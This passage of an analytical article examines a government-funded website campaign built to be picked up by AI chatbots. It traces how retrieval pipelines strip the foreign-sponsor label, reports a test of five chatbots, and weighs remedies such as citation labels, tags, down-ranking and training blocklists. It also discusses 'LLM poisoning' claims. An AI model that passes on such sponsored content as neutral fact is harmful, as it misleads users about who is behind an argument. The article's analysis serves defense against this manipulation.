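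These duties apply to agents, meaning people who act at a foreign client's request or under its direction. A company whose chatbot happens to retrieve an Allyvia page isn't doing that, so FARA doesn't require it to pass the label on.

### How the label gets lost

The February Allyvia article about a nuclear plant in Israel shows how easily this can happen. Someone might ask a chatbot whether the United States is building a reactor there.

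1. The search system extracts the main text of the page, which may already remove the footer and the label with it.
2. If the footer survives, the system may cut the page into passages. The article has about 5,000 characters, which makes seven or eight passages of the length that Market Brew's free tool uses. The label is in the last one.
3. The system scores each passage against the question. Several passages discuss the reactor, while the label contains only the names of a company, a country and a government department. It scores poorly, and the model never receives it.
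4. If the model does receive the whole page, the label is a line or two among dozens of sentences. The user asked about a reactor, so a short summary will probably leave it out.
5. The software adds a citation, usually with only the site's name or the article's title.

This can happen without anyone intending to hide anything, because most footers are clutter and a chatbot that recited them would be tiresome. But FARA's purpose depends on people seeing the statement and its sponsor together, and the two can be separated at each of these steps.

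A label at the top of the page would be more likely to reach the chatbot, because it would be in the same passage as the article's opening lines, which often state the main claim. Extraction software might still remove the label if it looked like a banner, so the safest place is the first paragraph, in a plain sentence such as "Allyvia publishes this article for the government of Israel."

### The Paxpoint test

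When Drop Site News asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint.org, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini flagged the Israeli connection, but Perplexity and Copilot did not.

The question made disclosure easier than usual, because a chatbot given a site's address is likely to open the site or search for its name. By July 2026 a search could also turn up news coverage, including the April Axios report that identified Paxpoint as the work of Parscale's team. The three chatbots that flagged the connection may therefore have learned it from journalists and not from the footer. A question about peace talks gives a chatbot no reason to look into who runs Paxpoint, which would be one source among many.

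Perplexity's "Yes" on military cooperation is closer to how people ordinarily use chatbots. According to YAC News, that answer gave no sign that a foreign government had paid for its top source. Gemini would be the most useful to test further, because it disclosed Paxpoint's sponsor but also listed Clock Tower sites as sources on technological cooperation. If it didn't name Israel as the sponsor when citing those sites, its disclosure about Paxpoint would be of little use to most users.

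These are single answers, but it is a bad sign that the two chatbots that failed had also cited the sites in other answers.

### Parscale and his critics

Parscale says he has hidden nothing. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the Washington Examiner, pointing to his public filings. He denied running a "foreign influence campaign" and said his firm was addressing demonstrably false claims that Iran had made and careless news outlets had amplified.

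He is right about the filings. Even a critical Examiner article said the campaign was more open than many foreign agents. His denial of foreign influence is much weaker. The Justice Department describes FARA as a tool for identifying foreign influence, and Parscale's firm registered under it because a foreign government was paying the firm to try to influence American opinion. His claim to be correcting falsehoods is true of some pages at most. Fact Signal's article on the Gaza death toll misuses a survey and supports its claims with links to its own network.

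Disclosure in a government database also does little for the person reading a chatbot's answer. The filings are useful to reporters, who know what to search for, but a chatbot user would have to suspect a particular site before looking it up.

Craig Holman, who works on government ethics and lobbying at the advocacy group Public Citizen, told the Examiner that Israel's efforts were "anything but normal lobbying activity". He said he had never heard of any other lobbying interest manipulating search results. The technique may be new for lobbyists, but businesses were already using it to sell products, and researchers had documented the Pravda network's effect on chatbots a year earlier. Holman also criticized "secretive" payments to social media influencers, a complaint that applies less well to websites with a label, even a badly placed one.

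Whether "manipulation" is a fair word depends mostly on whether the user learns who is behind the argument. A government that gets its argument into an answer under its own name is taking part in a debate. If the answer attributes the same argument to an unfamiliar institute or fact-checker, the user can't take the government's interest into account, and the campaign benefits from that even if every sentence is true.

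### Optimization, propaganda, covert operation or data poisoning?

The contract uses the word "optimization", which describes the technique accurately but leaves out that the client is a government at war that is promoting a view of that war.

"Propaganda" is a harsher word, but it has a long history in this area of law. Congress's statement of FARA's purpose refers to "propaganda activities", and the statute called the labeled material "political propaganda" until 1995, when Congress changed the term to "informational materials". If the word means one-sided publicity that a government pays for, it fits most of the Clock Tower pages, though it doesn't imply that they are all false.

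Clock Tower X registered, files its articles and labels its pages, and the contact address on Culturavia ends in clocktowerx.com. The project is therefore not covert in the usual sense of concealing its sponsor, although Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency, called it covert in a report that appeared in Libnanews' *Israel spent $46.5 million on a covert digital influence campaign* (2026). But the sites present themselves as separate organizations, each with its own name and mission. The Examiner's term, "front websites", is better because the sites look independent at first glance, but a careful reader can find out that they aren't.

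The weakest term is "data poisoning", which means placing text in training data to change how a model behaves. Drop Site News wrote that people often call Parscale's goal "LLM poisoning". But his contract doesn't clearly state that goal, and the published evidence shows only that the pages reached Common Crawl.

The claim has spread anyway. *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes models and their training data as "being deliberately manipulated". An AI system wrote that text, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organization's official view.

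### What the companies have said

Perplexity gave the most direct answer. Its spokesperson Beejoli Shah told Drop Site, in remarks Correio do Brasil published in Portuguese, that the company cites and links to several sources so that people can read the originals and draw their own conclusions. This is a reasonable defense of citations in general, but it works less well for a one-word answer whose top source names its sponsor only at the bottom of the page.

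Anthropic told the Examiner that it reviews cases of low-quality sources and tries to make them rarer. Its reply didn't address sponsorship, and a well-written government page could pass a quality review and still reach users without its label. Google declined to comment, and OpenAI didn't respond.

Some of the companies had known about the campaign for months. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, the center wrote to six companies in October 2025 and asked how they prevent content manipulation. TikTok answered, but OpenAI, Market Brew, Meta, Havas and Google's parent company, Alphabet, didn't. Market Brew's founder spoke to Axios the following April. Neither the Examiner nor the center lists Microsoft among the companies it contacted, although Copilot was one of the two chatbots that failed the Paxpoint test.

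The companies' older products offer some precedents. Since 2024, Google's search rules have treated mass-produced pages as spam if their main purpose is to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. YouTube began adding notices to videos from government-funded news publishers in 2018. In 2022 Microsoft said it would push the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik further down Bing's results. None of these rules settles what a chatbot should do with Allyvia. YouTube's rule probably wouldn't cover the sites because they aren't news publishers. To apply the spam rule, Google would have to decide what the sites' main purpose is, though Parscale's own statements would make that easier.

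### The Justice Department and Congress

The Justice Department's recent actions have mostly concerned agents who hide that they work for foreign interests. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*. Prosecutions already under way could continue, and in May 2026 a Miami jury convicted former congressman David Rivera of failing to register, among other crimes, according to FARA.us, a website that covers the law.

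On 16 September 2026, seven weeks after Drop Site's investigation, the Justice Department issued an unusual public warning about foreign agents. *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, quotes the department's warning about "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding" and similar deception. The warning was aimed at people who conceal their work for a foreign government, and Clock Tower X has declared its own, though a critic might still apply "false affiliations" to a fact-checking site that a government contractor runs. The passages Wiley quotes don't mention chatbots.

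A change in the labeling rules would matter more for this campaign. The Department of Justice proposed one in January 2025 in *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations*. The proposal would define "informational materials" for the first time and set more specific labeling requirements, according to FARA.us' *DOJ Finally Publishes Proposed Revisions to FARA Regulations*. Covington's *DOJ Signals it will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the department announced it was considering a final rule with "requested clarity on labeling digital media". The department gave no date and said it would adopt many but not all of the proposals, so the labeling part could still change. The posts FARA.us listed in November didn't include news of a final rule.

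Congress has been working on other parts of FARA. According to Covington, the Senate passed two bills in late 2025 to broaden what lobbyists disclose about foreign involvement, and another bill concerns nonprofits. Several states, including Texas and Louisiana, have passed their own foreign agent laws. As Covington describes them, these measures cover who must register and report, which isn't the problem here.

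### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy would be for chatbots to name the sponsor in the citation, for example "allyvia.org, published for the State of Israel". Chatbot companies would keep a list of sites that registered agents have declared, check each citation against it and add the client's name to any match. The list would need about a dozen entries for this campaign. If Ilan Manor is right that people no longer believe the Israeli state, naming it as the sponsor would make the sites much less useful to the campaign.

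A label beside the link wouldn't cover pages that a chatbot reads but doesn't cite. The system would also have to give the model the sponsor's name along with the passage. The model could then write "the Israeli government argues that the alliance saves American lives" instead of stating the claim as fact.

Such a list would miss anyone who hasn't registered. The Pravda network's sites would appear without a label, and users might take that as a sign of independence. Labels would hurt agents who obey the law more than those who ignore it. That is a reason to supplement the list with other evidence, such as published investigations, although a company would have to judge how good that evidence is.

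Machine-readable notices would make a list of declared websites easier to maintain. Each page's code would contain a standard tag with the agent's name, the foreign client and the registration number, which for Clock Tower X is 7649. Extraction software could keep that tag even when it discarded the footer. The Justice Department could require the tag in its new rule and publish the list itself. Anyone compiling such a list now has to work from copies of web pages that agents file one at a time.

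But a tag is useless if nobody reads it, as the neglect of llms.txt files shows. AI companies would have to commit to using the tag, and other websites could still copy the article without it.

Down-ranking would go further by making the sites less likely to reach the model. It would have less effect on narrow subjects, where a search finds few other pages to rank above them. Users can see and dispute a label, but nobody outside the company can easily tell that a page has been down-ranked, or why. Down-ranking would also be a mistake for questions about what Israel's government argues, because these pages are legitimate evidence of that.

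Developers could also use a short blocklist to exclude the sites from training data. This would take little effort, and it is the only one of these measures aimed at absorption. But it wouldn't remove copies and quotations elsewhere, and a model that had never seen a government's arguments would be worse at explaining them. Developers could instead keep the pages and attach the sponsor's name to the text, which might teach the model whose arguments they are.

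The main objection to all this is that AI companies would be judging political speech, which is a serious concern with down-ranking and exclusion. A company that down-ranked or excluded Israel's pages would have to decide what to do about pages from Qatar, Ukraine and the US government, and from domestic groups that make the same arguments with private money. Each decision would affect what millions of people read about a war, and governments would press for decisions in their favor.

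Doing nothing isn't neutral either. A chatbot cites only a few of the pages it consults, so its software already chooses among political sources. If the chatbot's company ignores who paid for those pages, the choice favors whoever has worked hardest to get their pages retrieved.

The objection applies much less to labels, because a company that repeats a FARA notice is only repeating what the agent has declared about itself. But labels based on FARA depend on how the US government applies the law. In September 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to investigate nongovernmental organizations with foreign ties for FARA violations, so an administration could use registration, and the resulting chatbot labels, against its critics.

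A company could reduce that risk by labeling every government-funded source, whether or not American law requires the source to register. The label would then appear beside Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, as well as Allyvia. Al Jazeera would object that it is a newsroom and not an advertising contractor, and the label would have to be precise enough to show the difference.
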